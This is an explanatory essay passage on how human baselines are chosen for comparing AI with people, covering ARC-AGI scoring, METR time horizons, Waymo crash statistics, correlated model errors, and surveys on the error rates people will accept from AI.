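ARC-AGI-2 is a set of puzzles made of coloured grids. Each puzzle shows a few grids before and after some hidden rule has changed them, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2025), in *ARC-AGI-2*, tested candidate puzzles on 407 people and kept only those that at least two people had solved. The results give several possible human scores:

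| Human score | What it measures |
|---|---|
| 60% | The average test-taker, according to ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test |
| 62% | Successful attempts on all candidate grids, including those later dropped |
| 66% | Successful attempts in the final set, counted by grid |
| 75% | Successful attempts in the final set, counted by puzzle |
| 100% | Puzzles in the final set that at least two people solved |

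ARC Prize's leaderboard lists the human score as 100%. Google's Gemini Deep Think scored about 85%, far above the average test-taker but below the leaderboard's human score. A journalist could have accurately reported either that AI had beaten people or that it hadn't, depending on which human baseline they used.

The panel's 100% score shows that people can solve the puzzles, but not that any one person can solve them all. If ten people each solved a random 60% of the puzzles, the chance that at least two of them solved a given puzzle would be 1 − 0.4¹⁰ − 10 × 0.6 × 0.4⁹, or 99.8%. The panel would score almost 100% although none of its members scored above 60%. A model that solved a random 60% on each run would do just as well if it had ten runs and a puzzle counted as solved when at least two runs solved it. It is therefore unfair to compare a panel's score with a model's score from a single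 run.

The selection rule also lets in some puzzles that few people can solve. If ten people try a puzzle that only one person in ten can solve, it has a 26% chance of passing, because the group may happen to include at least two people who can solve it.

An earlier version of the test, ARC-AGI-1, had a very different baseline. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), two people scored 97% and 98% on its private puzzles, and together they solved all of them. In *H-ARC* (2024), people recruited online averaged 76% on the public training puzzles and 64% on the harder public evaluation puzzles. Yet for 98.8% of these puzzles, at least one of the roughly ten people who tried each one solved it. The two private testers' scores would therefore be a poor guide to how an ordinary person does, even allowing for differences between the sets of puzzles.

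Chollet and colleagues found no clear link between participants' performance on these puzzles and their occupation, technical experience or mathematical background, so the choice between testing novices and experts matters less here than for most work. It matters much more for the PhD-level science questions described earlier.

### Effort, tools and marking

The participants in the ARC-AGI-2 study had a good reason to give up on hard puzzles. They received $115 to $150 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for each puzzle they solved. A typical attempt took 2.3 minutes and 62% of attempts succeeded, so ten minutes of ordinary puzzles with one grid each would earn about $13.50 in bonuses. Ten minutes spent on one hard puzzle with a 50% chance of success would earn $2.50 on average. Chollet and colleagues also counted looking at a puzzle for more than five seconds as an attempt, so anyone who then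 skipped it had failed. The average score therefore partly reflects how long people chose to try. They might well have scored higher with more time or a bonus that rewarded persistence.

The newest version, ARC-AGI-3, consists of 135 small games without instructions, so the player has to discover the rules and the goal. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* describes tests with 458 members of the public, who received the same information as the models and had one attempt at each game. Each game was completed by at least two people. But people finished only 145 (42%) of the 342 recorded plays of the 25 public games, which are easier than the private ones. Success ranged from 10 of 10 players on one game to 2 of 14 on another.

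The test doesn't compare models with that 42%. According to the foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), it scores how few actions a model needs to complete each level:

level score = (human actions / model's actions)²

The score is capped for models that use fewer actions than people. The human baseline is roughly the median number of actions among players who completed the level, so it excludes people who got stuck. A model that matches this baseline on every level has done better than a typical member of the public, who often didn't finish.

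ARC Prize originally scored models against the second-best human player, but switched to the median player because one lucky choice early in a game could decide who came second. If the second-best player needs 10 actions, the median player 14 and a model 20, the model scores (10/20)² = 25% against the second-best player and (14/20)² = 49% against the median. In practice, the new baseline and a higher cap together raised scores by only about half a percentage point.

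The rules also stopped a model once it had used five times the human number of actions on a level. ARC Prize considers the effect on scores negligible, since a model that slow could score at most 4% on that level. But players must complete the levels in order, so the model presumably could not attempt the later ones, which carry more weight.

Tools can matter even more than the choice of baseline. In one game, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.0% by itself and 97.1% with a *harness*, software that surrounds a model and can give it tools or a strategy. Researchers had built this harness after studying three other games from the same set. In another game, the model scored 0.0% with or without it. When ARC-AGI-3 came out in March 2026, ARC Prize left such software out of its official scores because people had solved the games without preparation or outside tools. That is fair for measuring how well a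 model handles something new. A company that would use the model with a harness should test it with one and let the people in its baseline use their normal tools too.

Readers can spot differences like these only if researchers report them. *STREAM (ChemBio)*, the reporting standard for chemistry and biology tests, requires developers to describe differences between the human test and the AI test. If they use a human statistic other than the mean or the measure used for the model, they must justify it. If they have no human baseline, they must explain why and offer another reference point. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared three developers' reports from spring 2025 with the standard and found noticeable departures from it.

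### Long tasks with few measured times

Researchers can test hundreds of people on puzzles that take a few minutes, but timing skilled people on work that takes days is much more expensive. METR's *time horizon* depends on such timings. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced it to track AI progress by the length of the tasks that models can complete. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains that METR runs each model about eight times on each task and fits a curve relating its success rate to the time a human expert needs. The 50% time horizon is the expert time at which the curve crosses 50%. A model with a two-hour horizon should succeed about half the time on tasks that take an expert two hours.

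In January 2026, METR (2026) released a new set of 228 tasks, 31 of which would take a person eight hours or more. It had measured human times for only 5 of those 31 and used estimates for the rest. In the previous set, 6 of the 14 tasks that long had measured times, so the measured share fell from 43% to 16%.

On the new tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of 320 minutes, with a confidence interval from 170 to 729. The interval was narrower than before because there were more long tasks. But METR calculates it by resampling the tasks and the model's runs, which doesn't account for errors in the human times. If experts needed half as long as METR estimates on every task, the horizon would be 160 minutes. Every model's horizon would halve, so the rate of progress would stay the same. If only the times for long tasks were too high, METR would also overstate the rate of progress, because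 those tasks mostly affect the results of the newest models.

Even a measured time can mislead when it leaves out failed attempts. METR takes the geometric mean of the times of people who succeeded. If two engineers finish a task in two hours and eight hours and a third gives up, METR counts the task as taking √(2 × 8) = 4 hours.

The forum post *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* argues that researchers should compare a model's success rate with people's on tasks of the same length, because people fail at long tasks too. METR plays down its data on human failures because it thinks participants had too little incentive to finish long tasks. The post's author thinks imperfect human data are still better than a fixed target of 50%.

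METR's concern is serious because the measure in *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* depends heavily on those data. The paper reports that if people with proper incentives did about twice as well on the longest tasks, Claude Opus 4.5's horizon on this measure would be only 35.9 minutes. The paper's estimate of when AI would reach human level moved much less, from early to late 2026.

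### Crashes that people don't report

In tests like these, researchers observe people's errors directly, but many everyday errors are never recorded. A human baseline that leaves them out makes people look better than they are. AI and human drivers, for example, follow different reporting rules. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, must tell the federal road-safety agency about any contact that causes or allegedly causes damage or injury. Most data on human drivers include a crash only if the police filed a report.

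Waymo's *Safety Impact* compares the two. By June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. They were in 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas, a reduction of 82%. The human figure includes a correction for the 32% of injury crashes that, by the agency's estimate, nobody reports to the police. Waymo corrects for this by dividing the police figure by 0.68, so the uncorrected human rate must be about 3.77 × 0.68 = 2.56. Other assumptions about unreported crashes would give these results:

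| Injury crashes that go unreported | Human injury crashes per million miles | Waymo's reduction |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.56 | 74% |
| 20% | 3.20 | 79% |
| 32% (the figure Waymo uses) | 3.77 | 82% |
| 50% | 5.13 | 87% |

Waymo's cars do much better than human drivers in every row, but the correction greatly increases the estimated number of crashes avoided. Waymo says its cars had 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance. Without the correction, the figure would be about 510.

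Crashes that set off an airbag are a useful check because Waymo doesn't correct them for underreporting, and they are also down by 82%. The correction would matter far more for crashes with minor damage. Waymo estimates in one place that people don't report 60% of property-damage crashes, which would multiply the police count by 2.5, and in another that they don't report 69.7%, which would multiply it by 3.3.

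Another mistake is to count human crashes and Waymo's crashes in different units. In 2022, US police recorded about 5.9 million crashes involving 10.5 million vehicles, over 3.2 trillion miles of driving. That is 1.9 crashes per million miles, but 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. Waymo counts each of its own vehicles that crashes, so the comparable human figure is 3.3. Using 1.9 would make Waymo's cars look about 1.8 times as dangerous, relative to human drivers, as they are.

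Location also affects the comparison. Human drivers have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in the San Francisco benchmark and 1.95 in the Phoenix one, so Waymo weights the human figures by where its cars drive. It can't adjust for time of day, although crash rates are generally higher late at night.

Waymo's baseline also includes drunk and distracted drivers. This is reasonable for estimating how its cars change overall safety, but sober, attentive drivers would be harder to beat. Waymo can't calculate a crash rate for them because nobody knows how many miles they drive. An insurance study that Waymo cites partly addresses this by adding a comparison with people driving cars from 2018 to 2021, which have better safety features. Over 25 million miles, Waymo's cars had 92% fewer injury claims than the general population of drivers and 90% fewer than people driving the newer cars.

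Hawkins (2026) reports that some safety advocates call Waymo's data incomplete. Waymo acknowledges that the 32% is a national estimate that may not fit its cities, that the comparison excludes motorways, and that it has not driven far enough to compare deaths separately.

The most striking result, 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or death, is also the most fragile. It implies only about three such crashes for Waymo, and three more would lower the reduction to about 90%. Waymo identifies these crashes from police reports. If it can't get a report in time, it marks the case "unknown", which presumably leaves the crash out of the count. But outsiders can check the calculations, because Waymo publishes its data and *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks*, a peer-reviewed paper by Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, describes the method.

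### People who work with AI

These baselines all describe people working without AI. Haupt and Brynjolfsson (2025) argue in *AI Should Not Be An Imitation Game* that researchers should more often test people and AI together, in what they call *centaur evaluations*. A hospital that gives its doctors an AI tool needs to know how well the doctors do with it, and separate scores for the doctors and the AI can't show that.

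*AI should not be an imitation game*, a project website from the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, expresses a human-AI team's performance as Y = f(K, L), where K is the computing budget and L is the minutes of human time. It recommends reporting f(0, L) for the person alone, f(K, 0) for the AI alone and f(K, L) for the two together. For example, an insurance clerk might judge 70% of claims correctly alone, the AI 80%, and the clerk with the AI 78%. If the employer measured only the clerk with and without the AI, it would see an improvement of 8 percentage points and miss that the AI did better without the clerk.

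Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026), in *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans*, add that benchmarks steer what developers build, so if success means beating a person who works alone, developers will aim to replace people. That may be a good reason to create other benchmarks, but it doesn't make a well-run solo baseline less accurate. They also make a more relevant argument about measurement, citing work by Bansal and colleagues. It shows that a model that is more accurate on its own can make a team perform worse, because people find it harder to predict when the model will fail. A company that chose a model by its solo score could therefore pick the wrong one for its staff.

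Evidence on whether people and AI do better together is mixed. Kulveit and colleagues cite a study in which people and AI appraising scientific evidence together were 89–96% accurate, better than either alone. In another study they cite, adding an AI teammate often reduced coordination, communication and trust. *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026) cites a meta-analysis by Vaccaro, which found that combining people and AI tends to fail in judgement tasks and succeed in creative ones. Checking an AI's answers is a judgement task, so adding a reviewer may not improve the result.

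The main objection to these proposals is that solo tests are cheaper and easier to repeat, and that some systems do work alone. Kulveit and colleagues accept this, and would keep solo tests for basic screening and save tests with real participants mainly for systems close to release. They also agree that driverless cars need thorough solo testing, although even a Waymo car can contact a remote worker for help in an unusual situation.

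Choosing the right participants is still a problem in team tests. People differ in how well they work with AI and how well they know the subject, so a researcher who recruits experienced AI users will probably get a higher team score. For a first trial, Kulveit and colleagues suggest giving programmers real software problems and comparing people alone, AI alone and two ways of working together. They would also record how often participants were right to accept or override the AI's suggestions, which would help show how often reviewers accept wrong output and reject correct output.

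The choice of tasks can also determine the result in advance. *CentaurEval* (2025), a benchmark for programmers working with AI, uses tasks designed so that a person and an AI do better together than either does alone. Such tasks can show which tools or working methods help a team most, but not how often teamwork helps in ordinary programming, because the benchmark excludes tasks that one side could do just as well alone.

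## Whether an AI should be allowed as many errors as a person

Once researchers have measured how often people err at a task, it seems natural to use that figure as the limit for an AI system. The case for doing so, which we can call the *parity argument*, runs as follows:

1. People do this task with an error rate of h.
2. We accept that rate.
3. The AI's error rate is no higher than h.
4. The AI's errors are no worse in kind.
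5. So we should accept the AI.

Premises 1 and 3 depend on a fair human baseline. Even with a fair baseline, the conclusion could still be wrong, because premises 2 and 4 are doubtful and the argument leaves out how one reader's errors relate to another's.

### The cost of waiting

If a hospital turns down an AI that errs as often as its doctors, its patients still suffer the doctors' errors. Waiting for a near-perfect system can therefore do a lot of harm. *How safe is safe enough?* (Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan, 2021) cites a RAND Corporation estimate suggesting that allowing driverless cars once they are 10% safer than the average driver, instead of waiting until they are nearly perfect, would save hundreds of thousands of lives over 30 years. The cars would start saving lives sooner, and their makers would learn faster from the extra miles.

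About 37,000 people died on US roads in 2018. If self-driving cars 10% safer than human drivers had replaced every driver, and deaths had fallen in proportion, about 3,700 of those people would have lived. At that rate, waiting ten years for better cars would mean about 37,000 more deaths. Waiting could still be right if an early release delayed the better cars, for example because a few shocking crashes turned the public against self-driving cars.

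*Two Reasons for Subjecting Medical AI Systems to Lower Standards than Humans* (Mainz, Munch and Bjerring, 2023) argues that a hospital may sometimes use an AI that is less accurate than its doctors. A cheaper system frees money for other treatment, and a faster one can find a disease while it is still curable. Suppose doctors detect a disease in 90 of 100 patients, but so late that treatment saves only half of them, or 45 people. If an AI detects it in only 80 patients, but a year earlier, when treatment saves three-quarters of them, 60 people are saved.

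Mainz and his co-authors accept that patients may be owed some minimum accuracy and that it matters where the savings go. A hospital might save money by using a slightly worse test for stomach cancer and spend the savings on better care for broken ankles. That could increase total welfare, but many philosophers would say it wrongs the cancer patients.

### Whether anyone accepts human error

Radiologists know they make many mistakes, but they don't necessarily find them acceptable. Maskell's *The practice of radiology needs to change* puts the error rate in everyday radiology reports at 3% to 5%, rising to 20% to 30% for complex scans. England produces about 40 million reports a year, so by his estimate at least a million contain errors. He treats this as a problem his profession has done too little to reduce. Hospitals tolerate the rate because they have had no better readers, and patients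 who tolerate it for that reason haven't agreed to the same rate from a machine.

This objection weakens premise 2, but it also makes it harder to defend leaving the work to people. If we tolerate human error only because we have no alternative, it stops being tolerable once an AI has a clearly lower error rate. An AI that only matches the human rate is no more accurate, so the case for using it has to rest on cost or speed.

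### Equal rates and unequal harm

Premise 4 can fail even when an AI misses no more cases than people do. The Radiological Society of North America describes a study of 1,961 chest X-rays, 1,231 of which showed something notable. A radiologist graded how serious each missed finding was without knowing whether the AI or a colleague had missed it. According to AuntMinnie's *Can AI help rule out ‘unremarkable’ chest x-rays?*, the hospital's reports caught 87.2% of the notable X-rays. When the researchers set the AI to catch about the same share, it made more critical misses than the reports did. Plesner, one of the researchers, thinks this is because radiologists take the patient's situation into account and the AI doesn't.

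The researchers could also make the AI more cautious. At its most cautious setting, it missed 0.1% of the notable X-rays, or about one, while the reports had missed about 158. But it then cleared only a quarter of the normal X-rays and left the rest for a radiologist. Whether the program satisfies premise 4 therefore depends on its setting.

Emergency doctors sometimes accept a higher error rate. *Did AI really beat ER doctors at ER triage?* points out that they favour deadly diagnoses over harmless ones that are more likely. Suppose 10 of 100 patients with chest pain are having a heart attack and the other 90 have heartburn. A doctor who suspects a heart attack in 40 patients, including all 10 real cases, is wrong 30 times. A program that always answers "heartburn" is wrong only 10 times, but it would send home all 10 patients who are having a heart attack.

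Some AI errors are also unlike any that a competent person would make. Rathkopf and Heinrichs (2023), in *Learning to Live with Strange Error*, give the example of an image classifier that labelled a slightly altered photograph of a panda as a gibbon, with 99% confidence. They also borrow a thought experiment from the philosopher Paul Humphreys, in which a man called Roger is nearly always right about which pictures show cubes but occasionally calls a cube a hippopotamus. We might then doubt that he knows what a cube is, however good his record. Rathkopf and Heinrichs conclude that being right 990 times in 1,000, when a doctor is right 950 times, doesn't by itself make an AI's judgement better justified than the doctor's.

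The record still counts for a lot. If the two give opposite answers to a yes-or-no question, and their errors are independent, the AI is right about 84% of the time:

(0.99 × 0.05) / (0.99 × 0.05 + 0.01 × 0.95) = 0.84

Errors that few people would make matter more when new cases differ from the old ones, because nobody then knows whether the AI's track record still applies. *Can artificial intelligence pass the Fellowship of the Royal College of Radiologists* examined 148 X-rays that more than 90% of radiologists had read correctly. The AI got 14 of them wrong. In one case, it labelled a pelvis normal when the X-ray showed Paget's disease, a bone disorder the AI had never been trained to find. Such mistakes are most dangerous when the AI works alone, since a human reviewer would probably catch most of them.

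In *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, Hill rejects the general idea that what is good enough in people is good enough in AI. He is writing about transparency and agrees that people often can't explain their decisions. But he argues that hidden human thought processes are stable, similar from person to person, and fairly safe, while those of AI systems vary widely and change fast. The same reasoning applies to errors. Hospitals have had decades to learn what tired radiologists miss, but far less time to learn what a new model misses. Hill's objection weakens as a system builds up a long record without changing.

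### Questioning, retraining and blame

A manager can ask a person why she made a mistake, send her on a course, or dismiss her. Her explanation may be less useful than it seems, since people often misjudge their own reasons, as the experiments with stockings and photographs suggest. Retraining works differently for machines. Lenskjold, Nybing and colleagues (2023) note in *Should artificial intelligence have lower acceptable error rates than humans?* that medical AI approved in the United States is usually "locked", so it gives the same result for the same X-ray on day 100 as on day one. It doesn't get tired, but it also doesn't learn from its mistakes until its maker releases a new version. That version can correct every copy at once, which no training course can do for a whole profession.

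Rathkopf and Heinrichs say that if nobody could have foreseen a strange error, nobody is to blame for the harm, and the victim needs a compensation scheme that doesn't require a culprit. Such a scheme would pay the victim, but unlike blame, it would do little to make anyone more careful unless the maker or the hospital had to fund it.

Susienka objects for a different reason: a person sentenced to life in prison, or refused cover for a life-saving treatment, deserves a decision from someone who understands what is at stake for her. If this is right, even an AI that never erred shouldn't make such decisions alone. The objection isn't a reason to demand a lower error rate from AI, and it hardly applies to routine work such as grading knee X-rays.

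### Copies that repeat the same error

Suppose two people each check the same 10,000 files for a problem that every file contains, and each misses it in 2%, or 200 files. If their errors are independent, the second person also misses about 2% of the first person's 200, so both miss only about 4 files. Now suppose a company runs one AI model twice on those files, and both runs miss the same 200. The second run catches none of the first run's errors. The model satisfies premise 3 exactly, but checking twice leaves 50 times as many errors as it does with two people.

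Real readers and models fall somewhere between these extremes. If p is the error rate and ρ is the correlation between two readers' errors, then:

share that both get wrong = p² + ρ × p × (1 − p)

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) measured such correlations among language models that judged which of two answers was better. Six leading models were right about 89% of the time on one benchmark. The errors of models from different companies correlated at 0.42, about as strongly as those of two Gemini models (0.40). Between a leading model and a weaker one that anyone can download, the correlation was only 0.07. If these correlations held in the example of the files, the results would be:

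| Two checks by | Correlation | Files that both miss |
|---|---|---|
| Independent readers | 0 | 4 |
| A leading model and a weaker one | 0.07 | 18 |
| Leading models from different companies | 0.42 | 86 |
| Runs with identical faults | 1 | 200 |

The weaker model would probably miss more than 2% of the files by itself, so the second row makes that pair look better than it is. Adding more leading models helps little. Under a standard formula, n judges with an average correlation of ρ are worth n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent judges. The average correlation among the six models is 0.44, so they are worth about 1.9 independent judges, and no number of similar models would be worth more than 2.3.

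When models are wrong, they often give the same wrong answer, and comparing their answers then doesn't expose the mistake. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on one set of multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same answer 60% of the time, against 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. In another set of 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. More accurate models gave the same wrong answer more often, even when they came from different companies. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) similarly found that, among AI agents in financial markets, the behaviour of more capable models was more correlated, and having the same maker made no significant difference.

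*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) shows how shared errors can make a majority vote less accurate than a single model. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one of the 15 models was right, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3%, compared with 90.5% for the best single model.

*Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) compared how far models' answers strayed on 62 tasks. Eight models strayed in nearly the same pattern, with an average correlation of 0.90, but the two best, Claude and Gemini, barely correlated with each other (0.12). A company that wants a second AI opinion should therefore measure the overlap on its own files instead of assuming that two brands will or won't differ.

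Faulty answer keys explain some of the errors that models share. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found questions on which all or nearly all of 37 models had chosen the same "wrong" answer because the test was flawed. But bad keys were a minor cause in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), which studied rough numerical estimates. Removing the 5.5% of questions with suspect answers changed the models' average shared error by only about 5%. Errors correlated at 0.91 between two answers from the same model and at 0.59 between answers from different models.

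Defenders of parity can reply that people don't err independently either, because some files are harder for everyone. Suppose 400 of the 10,000 files are hard, and each reader misses half of those but none of the others. Each reader still has an error rate of 2%, but about 100 files are now missed by both, even if they work separately. People with the same training also learn the same mistakes from it. In Beck and colleagues' experiment, 79% of the workers rejected the correct BlackBerry figure, so a second worker would usually have confirmed the first one's error.

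The right comparison is therefore between the measured correlations of AI errors and of human errors. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found that the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions had an average correlation of 0.77, and it cites earlier research that found correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. The human range comes from different questions, so the exact size of the gap is uncertain, but it is large.

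Shared errors can also fall repeatedly on the same people. Kim, Garg and colleagues simulated 20 firms that each interviewed the top quarter of applicants for a job. If the firms had ranked applicants at random, 0.75²⁰, or 0.3%, would have got no interview. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. Many of those applicants may have been unsuitable, and human recruiters would have agreed about some of them, but a good applicant whom the models misjudge has few other firms to try.

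Identical faults do have the advantage of being easier to find. If a model misses every file in a certain format, someone who discovers one miss can search for the others. A tired reader's 200 misses are scattered, so finding them means reading everything again.

### What people demand

Lenskjold and colleagues ran their survey after a new AI for grading arthritis in knee X-rays got its first patient wrong at a Copenhagen hospital. The team noticed how sceptical this made them, and asked staff at a morning conference how often people and AI should be allowed to make mistakes at this task. On average, the 44 respondents allowed humans an error rate of 11.3% and AI 6.8%.

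In an earlier test, the AI had an error rate of 13%, and studies had put the human rate on a similar task at 10% to 14%. The staff's limit for people was therefore roughly the error rate people achieve, but their limit for AI would have ruled out a system that performed about as well. However, the survey was small and included secretaries as well as radiologists. It also left out one person who would have allowed error rates of 30% for humans and 80% for AI. Including that person would make the average limits about 11.7% for humans and 8.4% for AI, and reduce the gap from 4.5 percentage points to 3.3.

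Shariff and colleagues asked 4,566 Americans in three studies how safe a car would have to be before they would ride in it. In the first study, only 11% of those asked about self-driving cars would ride in one that was 10% safer than the average driver. One reason was that people thought they drove unusually well. The median participant believed that 66% of accidents would disappear if everyone drove as they did.

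The third study separated participants' high opinion of their own driving from their distrust of machines. On average, they wanted a self-driving car to be safer than 79% of drivers, but they also wanted a human driver to be safer than 68%. Most of the strictness therefore applied to any other driver, human or machine, and the remaining 11 percentage points applied only to the machine. After being told that most people overrate their own driving, participants lowered their opinion of themselves as drivers and asked less of human drivers, but their demands on self-driving cars hardly changed.

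Arvidsson, Widén and colleagues (2026), in *Acceptable accuracy for medical AI*, sent questionnaires to 500 doctors and 500 other adults in Sweden. One described a nurse who decides which patients with chest pain need emergency care:

| | Emergencies caught, out of 100 | Other patients sent on unnecessarily, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| The nurse | 84 | 66 |
| AI, as doctors require | 95 | 50 |
| AI, as the public requires | 100 | 50 |

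In University of Gothenburg's *AI must outperform physicians*, Arvidsson points out that an AI can easily catch every emergency by declaring everyone ill. The hard part is catching them all while sending fewer healthy people for further care. Some current systems are far from meeting either goal. Digital Health's *ChatGPT Health fails to flag over 50% of medical emergencies* (2026) reports that, in one test, ChatGPT Health underrated 52% of serious emergencies and advised immediate care for 64.8% of people who were safe. The test used different cases from the Swedish survey, so the figures are only roughly comparable with the nurse's.

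The Swedish results don't prove a double standard. Participants saw how well the nurse did and said how well an AI should do, but they didn't say how well a nurse should do. They might have wanted 95 out of 100 from her as well. Fewer than half of the doctors and a third of the public replied, and people with strong views about AI may have been more likely to reply.

Specialists' demands depend on what the AI is for. Partridge, Janda and colleagues (2025), in *Attitudes Towards the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Dermatology*, asked 122 Australian dermatologists and trainees what level of error they would accept in two uses:

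| The AI must be | Screening by non-specialists | Helping a dermatologist diagnose |
|---|---|---|
| Better than the best dermatologist | 15% | 22% |
| As good as the best | 23% | 30% |
| Better than the average | 24% | 18% |
| As good as the average | 25% | 19% |
| As good as the worst | 7% | 4% |

About 52% of respondents wanted an AI to be at least as good as the best dermatologist at diagnosis, but only 38% wanted this for screening. The difference makes sense, because the alternative to AI in screening is a health worker without specialist training. Only 16% of those invited took part.

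People seem to care less about whether a person or an AI does the work when they have to weigh it against other things. In *The acceptability to patients with macular disease to have retreatment decisions*, patients with an eye disease ranked different ways of deciding on their treatment. They cared most about the error rate and a second check, and little about who did the work. Healthcare Purchasing News' *Survey Finds Patients More Likely to Trust Medical AI* (2026) still reports that a clinician's presence made people 18.4% more likely to choose a visit that used AI.

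### Prejudice or a reasonable precaution

A stricter standard for AI is reasonable where one of the objections to parity applies. For example, if one model will read every X-ray in a country, a fault in it can harm far more people than one radiologist's blind spot, and a second reading by the same model won't catch it.

A short record is another good reason to allow an AI fewer errors than a person. An AI that makes 11 errors in its first 100 cases has an estimated error rate of 11%, but its true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 6% to 19%. If a hospital's doctors have an error rate of 11% and it wants to be fairly sure that the AI is at least as accurate, it must therefore require a rate below 11% in a test of that size. A new doctor also has a short record, but the hospital can use her exams and the records of thousands of similar doctors to judge roughly what to expect.

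These reasons don't seem to explain all of the strictness in the surveys. The Copenhagen staff were judging a low-risk task, and a specialist later read every X-ray that the AI had graded. That removes much of the danger from severe or repeated errors, though the specialists couldn't undo a wrong referral already sent. The extra 11 points that Americans demanded of self-driving cars are also hard to interpret, because nobody asked the participants for their reasons. They may have been thinking of software faults that would affect thousands of cars, or may just have disliked the idea of a driverless car.

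*The AI Double Standard* (Manoli, 2024) found that when one AI acts immorally, people think worse of AIs in general, but they generalise less from one person to others. It is sensible to distrust a second copy of a model that has just failed, and the correlations between leading models give some reason to be wary of its competitors, but it is unfair to distrust a system that has nothing in common with the offender. The comparison with ordinary mistakes is loose because Manoli studied moral wrongs.

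People may be stricter with AI partly because they especially dislike harm from something meant to protect them. Shariff and colleagues describe an experiment in which people preferred a vaccine that failed 2% of the time to one that failed 1% of the time but had a 0.01% chance of causing harm. Given to a million people, the second vaccine would protect 10,000 more of them and harm 100. Unless that harm is much worse than the disease, choosing the first vaccine leaves people worse off. An employer or regulator who holds AI to a higher standard should therefore be able to say which danger the higher standard guards against, and should lower the standard if tests show that the danger is small.

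### Rival standards

The parity argument compares an AI with whoever does the work now, often an average worker. Mainz and colleagues prefer a comparison with the best human who is reasonably available, since the top specialist can't read every scan and some available doctors aren't very good. Their standard could be broadened to include any available process, including two doctors working together or a doctor working with an AI.

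Such combinations can be promising because people and AI fail on different cases. In *Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography by Radiologists*, a study from Singapore, an AI and consultant radiologists disagreed on 319 readings. The AI was right in 174 and the consultants in 145. Someone who could reliably tell which was right would make fewer errors than either, but people who check AI advice often can't tell.

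A third standard is to choose whatever causes the least expected harm, counting how severe each error is and what delay costs. Suppose a hospital has 10,000 scans to read, 100 of which show cancer. With one radiologist per scan, it misses 20 cancers and its backlog makes the diagnosis too late for 4 more patients, so 24 come to harm. With two radiologists per scan, it misses only 10, but the longer backlog harms another 16, which makes 26. An AI working alone would give every result the same day. Whether the hospital should use it depends on the standard:

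| The AI | As good as one radiologist (20 missed) | As good as the most accurate process (10 missed) | Least expected harm (24 or fewer harmed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misses 18 cancers | Accept | Reject | Accept |
| Misses 22 cancers | Reject | Reject | Accept |
| Misses 18 fast-growing cancers, each 1.5 times as harmful | Accept | Reject | Reject (harm of 27) |

Least expected harm is the most sensible aim here, because the other two standards ignore both the backlog and the type of cancer. But it requires the most information. The hospital has to know how many patients the delay harms, and someone has to decide how much more a fast-growing cancer counts than a slow one, which here is 1.5 times as much. If it counted 1.3 times as much, the AI in the last row would cause a harm of 23.4, and the hospital should accept it. Adding up harm also hides who suffers it. If all 18 missed cancers were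 in women under 40, because the AI had learned from older patients, the total would be the same, but the hospital would have good reason to send scans of women under 40 to a radiologist.

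## How the label "AI" changes a reviewer's verdict

People who hold AI to a stricter standard may also reject an answer from an AI that they would have accepted from a colleague. But if reviewers reject 30% of a model's translations and 20% of a human translator's, the model may just be worse at translating, so a test for a label effect has to keep the content the same. Experiments have found label effects in both directions, and sometimes none.

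### Losing faith in an algorithm

The idea that people are biased against algorithms comes in large part from *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015), which reports five experiments with about 2,400 people. In the first, 361 participants played a university admissions officer and predicted how well former business students had done compared with their classmates. They used eight facts about each student, such as test scores and work experience. A statistical model predicted the same outcomes from the same facts.

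The researchers randomly assigned participants to four groups. One group made 15 practice predictions and saw how they turned out, another saw how 15 of the model's predictions turned out, a third saw both, and the last saw neither. Everyone then chose whether their own predictions or the model's would decide their bonus, which was $1 for each prediction, out of ten, that came close to the truth. The model's predictions would have earned them $1.78 on average, compared with $1.38 for their own.

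Participants who had seen the model's results were less likely to choose it, even if they had seen it do better than they did. They had lost confidence in the model, while their own mistakes hardly affected their confidence in themselves:

| Results the participant had seen | Confidence in the model (1 to 5) | Confidence in themselves (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.04 | 2.70 |
| Their own | 3.17 | 2.47 |
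| The model's | 2.49 | 2.60 |
| Both | 2.63 | 2.66 |

Participants' attachment to their own judgement can't fully explain this. In another experiment, they chose between the model and a stranger who had taken part earlier, and seeing the model's results still made them less likely to choose it. The effect also appeared in two experiments on airline traffic, where people's errors were nearly twice as large as the model's, but in the smaller of these it was not statistically significant among participants who had seen the model do better.

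Some loss of confidence in the model was reasonable. In the larger airline experiment, people ranked US states by their number of air passengers. Participants who had seen no results expected the model to rank 30 of the 50 states exactly right and themselves to rank 17. The model managed about 6, and people managed about 2. Participants who had seen the model's results expected about 15 from it, which was closer to the truth. But they were wrong to bet on a human forecaster instead, because people were less accurate than the model.

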